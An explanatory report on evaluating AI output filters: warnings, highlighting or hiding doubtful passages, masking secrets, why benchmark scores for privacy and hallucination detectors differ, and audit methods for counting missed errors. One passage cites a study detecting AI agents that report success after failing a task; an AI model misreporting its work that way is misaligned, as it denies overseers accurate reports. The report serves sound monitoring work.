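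Some evidence weighs against marking text. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) describes an experiment in which 400 people answered questions, saw advice from GPT-4o and could then change their answers. About half of the advice was bad. A sentence reminding people to verify the information made them better at telling good advice from bad on logic questions from a law-school admission test, but it did not significantly improve their final scores. Each person answered only four questions, and the paper acknowledges that people may learn to ignore a warning they see constantly.

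Blanchard and colleagues conclude that warning users about possible errors gives the operator limited protection. They cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, although the correct information was elsewhere on its website.

### Highlighting doubtful passages or hiding them

Marking a doubtful sentence shows the user what to check. In *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization*, Kamei, Sakata and colleagues (2026) had 12 people answer quiz questions about fictional company documents. Participants saw an assistant's answer, which sometimes contained errors, and could click to open the documents. They got 78.1% of the questions right with no highlighting, 84.4% when the software highlighted doubtful sentences, and 87.5% when it used different colors for contradicted and unsupported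 sentences.

Adding a short explanation of each problem brought no further gain, with 86.9% right, even though participants tended to rank the more detailed displays as more useful. They opened the source documents about 9 times per 20 answers with explanations, compared with 12 with colors alone. Some may have relied on the explanation instead of checking, but the difference could be chance. An operator who asks users which display they like may therefore not learn which one helps them. The same caution applies to *Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025), which found that people preferred answers with every phrase color-coded by its likely accuracy and thought them easier to check.

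The highlighting in the quiz was also unusually accurate. The detector found all 104 faulty sentences and wrongly marked only 19 of 501 sound ones. In another test, Kamei and colleagues reversed the labels on half of the answers. Participants got 78.6% of the questions about those answers right, compared with 90.0% for the rest. The two halves contained different questions, so the labels may not explain the whole difference, but the result suggests that a poor detector could cancel the benefit.

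Another option is to hide only the doubtful part. Do and Geyer (2025), in *Hide or Highlight*, showed biographies written by ChatGPT to 148 employees of their company. About 43% of the facts in the biographies were wrong. They hid errors either by replacing the passage with "[..]" or by making it vague, so that "moving to Paris in 1950" became "moving to another country in the 1950s". Participants then judged whether a statement about the person was true, and could check a linked Wikipedia page.

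| Version of the biography | Correct judgments | Trust in the system, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 78% | 3.22 |
| Wrong passages highlighted | 66% | 3.23 |
| Correct passages highlighted | 78% | 3.31 |
| Wrong passages cut | 86% | 3.87 |
| Wrong passages made vague | 90% | 3.87 |

People were significantly better at judging statements when the errors were removed or made vague than when they were highlighted. The differences from the unchanged version could be due to chance. Highlighting may have done worse here than in the quiz because nearly half of each biography was wrong, so readers had a lot to check.

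This is good evidence for removing or softening a passage instead of blocking the whole answer, but only if the filter can identify which passages are wrong. Do and Geyer used human labels and corrected the vague sentences by hand, so their filter was in effect perfect. An ordinary filter would also cut true facts and miss some errors. The extra trust would then do harm by making readers less suspicious of the remaining errors.

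### Passwords and other secrets

An assistant can correct a wrong fee in its next message, but neither a correction nor a warning helps once a user has seen someone else's password. The operator therefore has to either mask the password or block the response.

Masking removes only the items that the filter finds. Suppose an answer contains five customers' account numbers and the filter finds each one with 80% probability, independently of the others. The chance that at least one number survives masking is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. A filter that blocks the whole answer when it finds any number would fail only if it missed all five, and the chance of that is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. In practice a filter tends to miss similar items together, so the gap would be smaller, but blocking is still safer when an answer may contain several secrets. However, if the filter mistakes one harmless order number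 for an account number, blocking withholds the whole answer from the user.

AWS lets operators choose a different action for each type of data, with separate settings for the user's message and the assistant's answer. A bank could block answers that contain passwords but only mask phone numbers. Datadog's security rule for companies that use Amazon's service, *Bedrock Agent Guardrails should have the Sensitive Information filter enabled*, requires blocking for highly sensitive data, partly because this keeps the data out of logs.

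Blocking doesn't fully achieve that. If an operator logs requests to the model, AWS's logs keep the user's original message whatever the filter does. The filter's own report also contains the original value, so software that stores the report stores that value too. The filter also doesn't check what an assistant passes to other software. For example, an assistant can write a customer's email address to a file unmasked, even if the filter would have removed it from the answer on the screen.

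## Do published error rates describe a filter in use?

Companies that make filters often quote benchmark scores as evidence of quality. When OpenAI released its Privacy Filter, it reported an F1 of 96% on PII-Masking-300k, a public test set of synthetic texts in six languages. With corrections to the test set's labels, the score rose to 97.4%, which OpenAI called state of the art.

Tests of the same model on other text produced very different numbers. In Tonic.ai's *Benchmarking OpenAI's Privacy Filter*, the model found only 10% of the personal data in a set of web pages. In *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood, 2026), it left at least one name in 66.6% of 1,067 American police reports.

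OpenAI doesn't promise 96% everywhere, but an operator choosing a filter often has only the published scores to rely on. Those scores can differ because of a weakness in the filter itself, which may handle some kinds of text badly. They can also differ because of the testing, if the labels are wrong or if testers count different units or define personal data differently.

### Three results on one test set

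The scores differ even on the same test set. Uppala ran the Privacy Filter on 2,000 examples from PII-Masking-300k. Priyadarshini and Ghanem (2026) used the same collection in *ASIRF* to compare the filter with their own method, in which a general model looks up each field's definition of sensitive data.

| Tester | Unit | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| de Bourcy and colleagues, at OpenAI | Tokens | 94.0% | 98.0% | 96.0% |
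| Uppala | Exact spans | 86.2% | 84.9% | 85.5% |
| Priyadarshini and Ghanem | Overlapping tokens | 93% to 94% | 80.0% | 86% |

By OpenAI's count, the filter missed 2% of the personal data. By Priyadarshini and Ghanem's, it missed 20%.

The unit of counting explains part of the difference. When de Bourcy and colleagues counted exact spans, as Uppala did, their F1 fell from 96.0% to 92.6%. The remaining gap of about seven percentage points may come from how each tester prepared the data. OpenAI dropped all label types without a counterpart among the filter's eight categories. A tester who kept those labels would have counted each one as a miss.

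### Correcting only the disagreements

A test counts an error whenever the filter disagrees with a label, even if the label is wrong. When de Bourcy and colleagues read the filter's apparent errors on PII-Masking-300k, they found many wrong labels. Some personal data had no label, and some other text was wrongly labeled as personal data.

OpenAI corrected the labels in two stages. It first used fixed rules to correct clear cases, such as a label on the placeholder "Unknown". The F1 of 96.0% already includes these corrections. OpenAI then used GPT-5.4 to check for missing labels in passages that the filter had flagged but the annotators had not labelled. This check found about 10,000 missing labels in 8,000 examples. Human reviewers checked 100 of GPT-5.4's decisions and agreed with all of them. When OpenAI left the passages with missing labels out of the count, F1 rose to 97.4%.

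The individual decisions are probably sound. Reviewers agreed with 100 in a row, which would be unlikely if more than about 3% were wrong, although they could see the model's decisions rather than judging blind. But the review covered only passages the filter had flagged.

Suppose a smaller test set, with similar rates, has 1,000 labelled items, and the filter finds 980 of them and flags 62 other passages. Precision is 94.0%, recall is 98.0% and F1 is 96.0%. A reviewer then decides that 30 of the 62 passages are personal data that the annotators overlooked. Without those 30, precision is 980/1,012, or 96.8%, and F1 is 97.4%. Each apparent false alarm that the reviewer removes raises precision and leaves recall unchanged, so F1 can only go up.

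But the annotators overlooked 30 items that the filter found, so they probably also overlooked some that it missed. The reviewer never sees those, because neither the annotators nor the filter marked them. If there were another 30, the filter would have found 1,010 of 1,060 real items. Its recall would be 95.3% and its F1 96.1%, almost the same as before the correction.

OpenAI also tried reviewing labelled passages that the filter had not flagged. GPT-5.4 agreed with human reviewers on only 85% of these, so OpenAI left the labels unchanged. This was the cautious choice, since removing wrong labels would have raised recall.

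Correcting a label that the filter disagrees with lowers the filter's measured error rate. The rate would rise if someone corrected the labels in cases where the filter and the label agree but are both wrong. To find those cases, someone would have to label a random sample of the text from scratch without seeing the filter's output.

Tests for unsupported claims have the same problem. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) combined nine test sets in which people had marked unsupported or false passages. GPT-5-mini, prompted to find these passages, at least partly marked 7,542 of 10,066. GPT-5.4 then reviewed the 2,524 that GPT-5-mini had missed completely and attributed 64% of them to labelling errors. If GPT-5.4 was right, removing those labels would raise the share found from 75% to 89%. But no person checked its decisions, and this review also covered only disagreements.

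### Benign, questionable and unwanted

Some disputed labels aren't mistakes, because people disagree about what counts as unsupported. FaithBench, the collection of difficult summaries on which Tamber and colleagues tested their judge, has three grades for such text. Bao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FaithBench*, define them as follows:

- Benign text clearly goes beyond the source, but a reader would accept it because it is common knowledge or follows logically.
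- Questionable text is a borderline case, and whether it counts as unsupported depends on whom one asks.
- Unwanted text either contradicts the source or is neither supported by it nor true.

Most of the 11 annotators were specialists in this field, but they still found the middle grades difficult. Bao and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. After the annotators had discussed their differences, alpha was 0.75 for telling fully supported summaries from unwanted ones, 0.68 when benign summaries joined the supported group, and 0.58 when questionable summaries formed a third group. Before the discussion, agreement was sometimes no better than chance.

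The number of summaries that count as bad depends on which grades are included. Of the summaries by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 49% were bad if only unwanted text counts, and 84% were bad if all three grades count. A filter that flagged exactly that 84% would have a precision of 100% under the broad definition and 59% under the narrow one.

FaithBench also shows that a benchmark can make filters look worse than they would in ordinary use. The best detector that Bao and colleagues tested, GPT-4 Turbo, had a balanced accuracy of 58%, where guessing gives 50%. Detectors often disagreed on these articles, and at least one is wrong whenever they disagree, so an operator should expect better results on ordinary summaries.

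### Counting tokens, spans, claims and documents

De Bourcy and colleagues also tested the Privacy Filter on CredData, a collection of program code containing both real passwords and harmless text that resembles them. The same filter output had an F1 of 84% when measured by tokens and 62% when measured by exact spans.

If an access key is ten tokens long and the filter marks nine of them, scoring by tokens gives 90% recall and 100% precision. Scoring by exact spans gives two errors, because the filter missed the correct span and flagged a wrong one. Token scoring seems fairer here, since a thief could do little with one token of a key. It is less suitable for names, because "Souza" may still identify the person after the filter masks "Ana de". Token scoring also gives long items more weight, so a 40-token key counts as much as 20 two-token names.

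Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues (2026), in *RedactionBench*, propose a compromise called the R-Score. It gives partial credit for partly covered items and ignores unimportant differences, such as whether the filter masks the brackets in a phone number. Suppose a document has ten items that must be removed. The filter fully covers eight, half covers one, misses one and wrongly masks three short passages elsewhere. It earns 8.5 points out of 10, and the three false alarms add 3 to the denominator, so the R-Score is 8.5/13, or 0.65. The exact-span F1 for the same output would be 0.73.

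The Privacy Filter had an R-Score of 0.58 on the benchmark's 200 documents, most of which began as real forms, letters and reports. The best large general models scored 0.71, and the combined decisions of 85 people scored 0.77 on a subset of 48 documents. Given those scores, 0.58 is not as poor as an F1 of 58% would be.

The unit matters even more when a vendor measures errors per claim and an operator blocks whole answers. If a filter wrongly flags 2% of supported claims, and its errors are independent, it will flag about a third of clean answers with 20 claims (1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%). The table gives the share of clean answers that such a filter would flag.

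| False positive rate per claim | 5 claims | 20 claims | 50 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2.5% | 9.5% | 22% |
| 1% | 4.9% | 18% | 39% |
| 2% | 9.6% | 33% | 64% |

To flag only 5% of clean answers with 20 claims, the filter would need a false positive rate of about 0.26% per claim. Errors tend to cluster, so the share of answers flagged at that rate would be lower.

Recall for unsupported claims is higher when measured per answer than per claim, because the filter needs to catch only one unsupported claim to flag the answer. If it independently catches each unsupported claim half the time, it will flag 87.5% of answers that contain three. A vendor that reported false alarms per claim and recall per answer would make both numbers look good.

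For personal data, recall looks worse when measured per document than per name, because one missed name is enough to expose someone. Walia and colleagues counted a police report as a failure if a single name remained, even in a narrative of 10,000 words. Assuming again that errors are independent, a filter that finds each name with 95% probability will leave at least one in 64% of reports that mention 20 names. At 98%, the same will happen in reports with 50 mentions. A filter can therefore have high recall per name and still leave a name in two thirds of the reports.

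Walia and colleagues found that Presidio, one of the tools they tested, left a name in 71.3% of the reports. Their own tool, bc2, which uses GPT-4.1, did so in 2.1%. However, they had improved bc2's instructions by studying its errors on the same reports, and they acknowledge that its error rate may be too low as a result.

The bc2 study also gives an error rate from actual use. Prosecutors in California use the tool to hide names and other clues to race before they decide on charges. Offices that used it in 2025 reported incomplete redaction in about 0.7% of the reports it processed. In the researchers' test, the latest version left something it should have removed in 6.7% of reports, and the original version in 30.0%. The test's strict automatic reviewer explains some of the difference, but prosecutors could also report only the leaks they noticed.

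### Whose data counts as personal

SPY is a collection of synthetic legal questions and medical consultations. Its labels cover only the personal data of the person asking. If a user writes that a landlord named Peter Novak won't return a deposit, masking the landlord's name counts as a false alarm. SPY also contains unusual types of account numbers, which the Privacy Filter tends to miss.

Without tuning, the filter had a precision of 41% and an F1 of 55% on SPY. De Bourcy and colleagues then trained it further on part of the collection. F1 rose to 88% with 1% of the training texts and to 96% with 10%.

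OpenAI reasonably presents this as evidence that customers can easily adapt the filter. But it also shows that the original 55% is a poor measure of how well the filter recognizes personal data, because the model could already recognize names and much of what it had to learn was whose names to leave alone. A bank that wants to stop its assistant from revealing other customers' details might prefer the version that scored 55%, since the tuned one has learned to ignore other people.

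People don't agree on a policy either. Brynjólfsson and colleagues divided the sensitive text in their documents into items that everyone should hide, such as access keys, and items that depend on context, such as a phone number, which is harmless in a public directory but may not be in a medical record. The 85 participants hid 89.4% of the items that everyone should hide and 47.7% of those that depend on context. Some participants hid almost all of the context-dependent items and others hid almost none, so a filter that matched one person's choices would make many errors when judged by another's.

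As an extreme case of differing definitions, Priyadarshini and Ghanem included two fictional worlds with their own kinds of secret, such as a "Temporal Clearance Level". The Privacy Filter found 22% of the sensitive items in one world and 35% in the other. None of its eight fixed categories covers a clearance level, so it missed items mainly because nobody had given it the policy that made them sensitive.

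General models that could look up the definitions did much better. Ministral 14B, an open model, found about 91% in both worlds. For an operator with unusual requirements, whether a filter accepts new definitions therefore matters more than its score on standard ones. However, when the same model searched financial text, it had higher recall than the Privacy Filter (80% compared with 27%) but lower precision (51% compared with 68%).

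### Detectors away from their training data

Even with good labels and a suitable policy, a filter may do worse on unfamiliar text. Huang and Lane measured this for seven detectors of unsupported or false text, using 6,461 examples covering summaries, translations, biographies, descriptions of structured data and two kinds of question answering.

Two of the detectors, LettuceDetect and a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, were trained on RAGTruth, the collection of labelled answers that many of the results for small detectors rely on. PsiloQA is a token classifier trained on synthetic errors. GPT-5-mini received only written instructions. The table gives F1 for the marked passages on five of the nine test sets.

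| Detector | RAGTruth answers | RAGTruth summaries | FaithBench summaries | Older summaries | Mu-SHROOM answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, trained on RAGTruth | 86.5% | 83.5% | 32.3% | 35.7% | 43.5% |
| LettuceDetect | 83.3% | 69.5% | 30.7% | 55.9% | 46.3% |
| PsiloQA | 7.2% | 5.3% | 22.5% | 54.7% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, prompted | 60.3% | 54.1% | 38.7% | 51.4% | 64.2% |

The detectors trained on RAGTruth were far ahead on RAGTruth but much weaker elsewhere. GPT-5-mini's F1 varied less across the six tasks, with a standard deviation of 7 percentage points, compared with 19 for the Llama 2 model and 21 for LettuceDetect. The Llama 2 model had a slightly higher average F1 than GPT-5-mini (51.8% compared with 49.8%), but two of the six tasks came entirely from RAGTruth. When Huang and Lane judged whole sentences instead of marked passages, GPT-5-mini had the best average.

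Letting GPT-5-mini reason before answering raised its average from 42.5% to 49.8%. Automatically tuning its prompt on five examples per task brought no further gain. The tuning improved results for summaries but worsened those for open questions, probably because five examples were too few.

PsiloQA shows how a test set can make a poor detector look good. On a set of older summaries, it had a sentence-level F1 of 90.6%, the best of any detector. But 91% of those summaries contained unsupported text, and they averaged about 20 words, so most were probably a single sentence. Huang and Lane averaged the F1 of each response, so a detector that flagged every one-sentence summary would score about 91%. On RAGTruth's answers to questions, where unsupported text is much rarer, PsiloQA's sentence-level F1 was 9.4%. One reason is that 96% of its training examples contained an error.

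The same averaging probably exaggerates how well the RAGTruth detectors do on RAGTruth itself. A clean response seems to get a full score if the detector flags nothing. Only about 18% of RAGTruth's answers to questions are bad, so a detector that never flagged anything would score about 82%, well above GPT-5-mini's 60.3%. Its developers' test showed that LettuceDetect can detect bad text in RAGTruth, but part of its drop on other test sets comes from the change in how common bad text is rather than from unfamiliar writing.

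Huang and Lane found that the trained detectors tended to flag about the same share of text as people had marked in their training data, whatever the new data was like. An operator can therefore get some idea of whether a detector will flag too much or too little by comparing the share of bad text in its training data with the share in the assistant's answers.

Unfamiliar formats can also cause errors. AlignScore, a detector that checks whole sentences, often flagged correct descriptions of businesses when the source was a structured record instead of prose. Only about a quarter of its flags on these descriptions were right, and Huang and Lane suggest that its training data contained no such records. Training on similar data does not guarantee accuracy. FAVA, another trained detector, had an F1 of only 23.5% on the test set its own developers made.

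### The Privacy Filter on 32 benchmarks

Uppala's test of the Privacy Filter is the broadest so far, with 32 benchmarks in 14 languages. The table gives the filter's results on six English collections of personal data, along with the F1 scores of Presidio and GPT-4o.

| Test set | Filter's precision | Filter's recall | Filter's F1 | Presidio's F1 | GPT-4o's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PII-Masking-300k | 86.2% | 84.9% | 85.5% | 43.1% | 54.3% |
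| Nemotron, general documents | 46.4% | 70.4% | 55.9% | 43.8% | 47.8% |
| Kiji, customer support | 46.2% | 84.1% | 59.6% | 43.0% | 42.0% |
| Gretel, finance | 63.8% | 49.0% | 55.4% | 38.8% | 57.6% |
| SPY, medical | 32.4% | 81.8% | 46.4% | 27.3% | 70.2% |
| SPY, legal | 31.4% | 81.4% | 45.3% | 28.5% | 58.7% |

The filter's F1 on PII-Masking-300k was about 26 percentage points higher than on any of the other datasets. An operator who chose it for that score would probably find that it performs worse in use.

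The ranking of the tools was more consistent, at least for Presidio, which did worse than the Privacy Filter on all six collections and on the police reports. The Privacy Filter did better than GPT-4o on the first three collections but worse on the other three. A ranking may therefore hold across different texts when one tool is clearly better, but an operator can't count on it.

On most of these collections, the filter found most of the personal data but raised many false alarms. Uppala warns engineers to expect "false-positive rates of 40–55%" outside finance. This figure appears to be the share of flags that are wrong. The share of harmless text that the filter flags would be far lower, because most words in a document aren't personal data.

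The worst results came from twelve collections of names in encyclopedic text, where F1 was 40% for English, 4% for Persian and 3% for Ukrainian. Uppala attributes the low scores to a change of domain. A difference in policy may also contribute, because the filter targets private individuals and many people in encyclopedic text are public figures. That difference can't explain why English scored so much higher than Ukrainian. An unfamiliar alphabet isn't enough to explain that gap either, because de Bourcy and colleagues found an F1 of 90% on synthetic personal data in Russian, which uses nearly the same script.

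### Why Tonic.ai found the opposite

Tonic.ai tested the filter on more than 500 real web pages, health records, legal documents and transcripts of customer calls. Precision was between 77% and 85%, but recall was only 38% on health records and 10% on web pages. Uppala had mostly found high recall and low precision, so an operator would worry about leaks after reading Tonic.ai's test but about false alarms after reading Uppala's.

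Tonic.ai's competing product, Textual, had an F1 of 92% to 99% in the same test. Textual was trained on the kind of text and labels that Tonic.ai uses. That advantage is a reason to compare the products cautiously, but it doesn't explain why the filter's errors were mostly misses.

The matching rule doesn't explain the difference in recall either. Tonic.ai counted tokens, while Uppala counted exact spans, which is stricter and normally lowers recall, yet Uppala found the higher recall.

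Tonic.ai suggests that OpenAI configured the filter to flag text only when its confidence is fairly high. That setting may contribute to the misses, but Uppala also used the released model without retraining it and found the opposite pattern. In OpenAI's test on PII-Masking-300k, recall was higher than precision.

Priyadarshini and Ghanem's results are useful here because they ran the same filter on several kinds of text with the same scoring rule.

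| Test set | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| SPY | 44% | 86% |
| Cybersecurity | 73% | 53% |
| Finance | 68% | 27% |
| Healthcare | 73% | 21% |

Both patterns appear in this one experiment. All four collections are synthetic, so a difference between real and synthetic text can't be the whole explanation. The content and the definition of sensitive data change from row to row.

Both patterns would appear if the test and the filter defined personal text differently. The filter would seem to raise too many false alarms if the test labeled less text as personal than the filter does, as SPY does by ignoring everyone but the author, and would seem to miss too much if the test labeled more. Uppala's finance collection fits this explanation. It was the only one of the six where recall was clearly lower than precision, and the filter's misses there included employers' names and descriptions of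 benefits, which aren't among the filter's categories.

Tonic.ai's examples of what the filter missed include the address of an office suite and a tea company's email address for orders. OpenAI's definitions cover only addresses and emails that belong to private people, so under them the filter correctly left both unmarked. Web pages are full of business contact details, and health records are full of dates, which the filter should mark only when they identify someone.

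John Snow Labs, which sells software for removing personal data from medical records, tested the Privacy Filter on real clinical notes. Recall was 64% and F1 was 55%, which implies a precision of about 48%. Recall was much higher and precision much lower than in Tonic.ai's test on health records. John Snow Labs had not forced ambiguous medical labels into OpenAI's categories. If it treated the text with those labels as harmless, the filter would have had fewer chances to miss something and more chances to raise a false alarm, which would explain the direction of both differences. The two companies also used different notes, so this explanation is only a possibility.

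The filter's low recall on web pages probably reflects a real weakness as well as a difference in definitions. Tonic.ai trained the filter further on its own labelled documents. With 500 documents from all four fields, F1 on health records reached 92%. As with SPY, such a quick improvement suggests that the filter mostly had to learn a different labelling policy. On web pages, F1 was only 45% after 500 documents and 82% after 10,000. A change of policy alone should have been easier to learn. Tonic.ai attributes the slow progress to the variety of formats on real web pages, including disguised contact details and forum usernames.

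## Can missed errors be counted in live traffic?

Uppala and Tonic.ai could count the Privacy Filter's misses because their test texts were labeled. Live traffic has no labels, and operators usually send only flagged answers to human reviewers, who therefore see the false alarms but not the misses.

*Persona Guardrail* (2026), which describes a filter for companies' AI agents, warns that the rates at which a filter allows and blocks text are not estimates of its error rates. If a filter's block rate falls from 1% of answers to 0.5%, the assistant may have improved, or the filter may have started to miss half of the bad answers.

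### Why complaints don't fill the gap

Users can report a bad answer only if they notice it's bad. Someone who asks a bank's assistant about a fee usually doesn't know the right fee, and a person whose phone number the assistant gives to a stranger never sees the conversation. Repetition loops are an exception, because anyone can spot them.

Users rarely rate answers. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) followed 372 users of Cider Chat, a coding assistant, for nine weeks. They clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. The paper proposes judging satisfaction from the tone of the user's next message, which covers about two thirds of conversations. The remaining third have only one user message, so this method would miss, for example, a bank customer who asks about a fee, believes the wrong answer and leaves.

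Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how Pinterest directly estimates the share of views that go to posts breaking its rules. This share correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports. They say this is partly because people underreport many harms and don't report content they were looking for.

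The number of complaints is a poor guide to the number of errors, but complaints are still useful for finding out what kinds of error get through. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) compared answers that models revised with and without the user's feedback. Revisions that used the feedback fixed the problem significantly more often, but language models judging the revisions frequently chose the version that had not fixed it. A complaint can therefore reveal an error that a model judge would miss.

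### Auditing the answers that passed

To count misses, an operator has to review a random sample of the answers that the filter let through. Suppose an assistant writes 100,000 answers and the filter flags 1,000 of them. Reviewers check 200 of the flagged answers and 1,000 of the others:

| | Answers | Reviewed | Bad among those reviewed | Estimated bad in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 200 | 120 | 600 |
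| Passed | 99,000 | 1,000 | 5 | 495 |

The filter caught about 600 bad answers and missed about 495, so its false negative rate is 495/1,095, or 45%, even though only 0.5% of the answers it passed were bad. It also flagged about 400 of the 98,905 good answers, a false positive rate of 0.4%.

Simply pooling the 1,200 reviewed answers gives the wrong error rates, because reviewers checked one in 5 flagged answers but only one in 99 passed answers. The pooled sample includes 120 bad answers that the filter caught and 5 that it missed, so the false negative rate would appear to be 4%. The false positive rate would appear to be 7%.

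Medical researchers call this verification bias. Doctors often give the definitive test mainly to patients who screened positive. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that this makes the screening test look more sensitive and less specific than it is. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an example with 500 patients, in which a scan's sensitivity was 91% when counting only patients who had a biopsy, but 57% after correcting for those who did not.

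The correction removes the bias, but the result can still be very imprecise. In the audit above, the estimate of 495 misses comes from five bad answers in 1,000. The 95% confidence interval for the share of passed answers that are bad runs from 0.16% to 1.16%. That means about 160 to 1,150 misses and a false negative rate of 21% to 66%. This range doesn't include the uncertainty about the flagged answers.

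Even if none of the checked answers were bad, up to about 0.3% of all passed answers could still be bad, in which case the filter would be missing a third of all bad answers. Cronin and Vickers describe a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%, because none of the checked patients with a negative result had the disease. They calculate that if one of those patients had had the disease, the corrected sensitivity would have been 70%.

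A larger audit narrows the range for the false negative rate, but slowly. If reviewers checked 10,000 passed answers and found 50 bad ones, the range would narrow to between 38% and 52%. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* that a usable estimate of a detector's sensitivity requires about 100 confirmed faults. To find that many, reviewers would have to read about 1,000 texts if 10% were faulty, or about 9,000 at the 1.1% rate in the example.

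A fault is sometimes too rare for a filter's catch rate to be measured. *FACTWASH* (2026) tests a filter for AI rewrites that turn hearsay into fact. It reports no catch rate where such rewrites were too rare in the notes that assistants saved to memory. Planting artificial faults would provide more cases, but the result would apply only to faults like the planted ones. Mohl and colleagues used planted faults to develop their detectors and excluded those faults from the reported error rates.

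### Reviewing likely errors more often

An operator can learn more from the same number of reviews by concentrating on answers that are more likely to be bad. Suppose 10,000 of the 99,000 answers that passed the filter scored just below its threshold. Reviewers check 500 of these doubtful answers and 500 of the other 89,000. They find 20 bad answers in the first sample and one in the second.

The estimate weights each bad answer found in review by the number of answers it represents. Reviewers checked one in 20 of the doubtful answers and found 20 bad ones, each of which counts as 20 misses. They checked one in 178 of the other answers and found one bad one, which counts as 178 misses. The estimated total is 20 × 20 + 178 = 578 misses.

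This is called inverse-probability weighting, because each answer's weight is one divided by its chance of selection. If *q*ᵢ is the chance that reviewers check answer *i*, the estimated false negative rate is

FNR = (sum of 1/*q*ᵢ over the bad answers that passed) / (sum of 1/*q*ᵢ over all bad answers found)

The review found 120 bad answers among the flagged ones. Each had a one-in-five chance of being reviewed, so together they count as 600. Adding the 578 that the filter missed gives 1,178 bad answers, so the false negative rate is 578/1,178, or 49%.

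If the two groups really contained 400 and 95 misses, this audit of 1,000 answers would be about as precise as a simple random audit of 2,000. However, its estimate would depend heavily on the few bad answers found in the larger group. The estimate would have been 40% if reviewers had found none there and 56% if they had found two.

Pinterest uses this kind of weighting for a filter that decides which posts can skip human review for low quality. *PINSIEVE* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how people review the posts that the filter holds back and audit only a sample of those it passes. The system records each post's chance of being audited, which is needed to calculate the weights later. In use, the filter passed 42% of posts with an estimated false negative rate of about 13%. The previous system passed 20% with a slightly higher estimated rate.

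Gao and colleagues also cap extreme weights so that one rarely sampled post can't dominate the result. The cap makes the estimate more stable but tends to make the estimated false negative rate too low, because the largest weights usually belong to bad posts that passed.

The same uneven review can spoil retraining. In one test, Gao and colleagues set the threshold so that half of the posts skipped review. The filter missed 72% of the low-quality posts when retrained mainly on its own observed errors, and 16% when retrained on a random sample.

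Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, combine grouping with weighting inside each group. Applied to the answers a filter has passed, their method would work like this:

1. Software divides the answers into groups, for example by topic or score.
2. It gives each group a share of the reviews equal to the group's share of the answers.
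3. Within each group, it picks suspicious answers more often.
4. Reviewers label the chosen answers, and software weights each label to undo the uneven selection.

If group *j* contains *N*ⱼ answers, makes up a share *w*ⱼ of the total and receives *n*ⱼ reviews, the estimated share of bad answers is

Σⱼ *w*ⱼ × (1/*n*ⱼ) × Σₖ *z*ⱼₖ / (*N*ⱼ*q*ⱼₖ)

Here *z* is 1 for a bad answer and 0 for a good one, and *q* is the chance of picking that answer in a single draw from its group.

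Marsigli and Lopez de Haro tested the method on six classifiers, none of which filtered text. For one that reads handwritten digits and is wrong about 1% of the time, the method's estimate from 100 labels had about one ninth the squared error of random sampling, which would have needed roughly 900 labels to match it. The gain was much smaller for a loan-default classifier, where random sampling would have needed only about 1.4 times as many labels. On another set of digits, weighting without groups did better than the combined method.

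Sampling suspicious posts too heavily makes the estimate less precise. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, picking posts in proportion to their views and a risk score narrowed the confidence interval by 46% compared with using views alone. Squaring the risk score narrowed it by about another 15%. But raising the score to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as using the plain score did, because ordinary posts then had tiny chances of selection and very large weights. Pinterest adds a small constant to every score so that the audit can find violations even in posts with a risk score of zero.

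If the sampling uses the filter's own score, few reviews will go to errors that the filter missed with high confidence. A general model's score is not always better. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested ways to find cases where an AI agent reports success after failing a task. The 10% of cases that the best judge rated most suspicious contained 13% of these false reports, hardly more than a random 10% would. The top 10% from a small trained detector contained 72%.

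Disagreement between models can be a better signal. In the study of heart-disease answers by Masimov and colleagues, a stronger model rechecked 300 claims that the original checker had accepted, and disputed 11. In a blind review, the doctor found errors in 3 of those 11 and in 2 of 89 claims chosen at random from the rest. After weighting these results, the researchers estimated that about 3% of accepted claims were wrong, or about 452 of 14,274.

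The checker had also correctly rejected 284 wrong claims, so by this estimate it missed about 61% of all errors (its false negative rate). The confidence interval for the number of errors among the accepted claims runs from 95 to 963, so that rate could be anywhere from 25% to 77%.

Running a filter several times can't replace such an audit. In the same study, a single run caught 36% to 41% of the errors that at least one run flagged. That calculation leaves out errors that no run flagged, so the true recall must be lower.

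### Using a judge and correcting its count

Human reviewers are slow, so an operator may prefer to have a general language model judge the answers that passed the filter. The model can check far more answers, but its own errors distort the count of missed errors.

Suppose the judge flags 10% of the answers. Earlier tests against human labels showed that it has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. If a share *π* of the answers is really bad, the share it flags is

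*p* = 0.80*π* + 0.05(1 − *π*)

The first term is the bad answers that the judge catches and the second is its false alarms. Solving for *π* gives the Rogan-Gladen formula, which two epidemiologists published in 1978 for medical screening:

*π* = (*p* + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = (0.10 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.067

About 6.7% of the answers are bad, although the judge flags 10%. Out of 10,000 answers, it would catch 533 of the 667 bad ones and wrongly flag 467 good ones.

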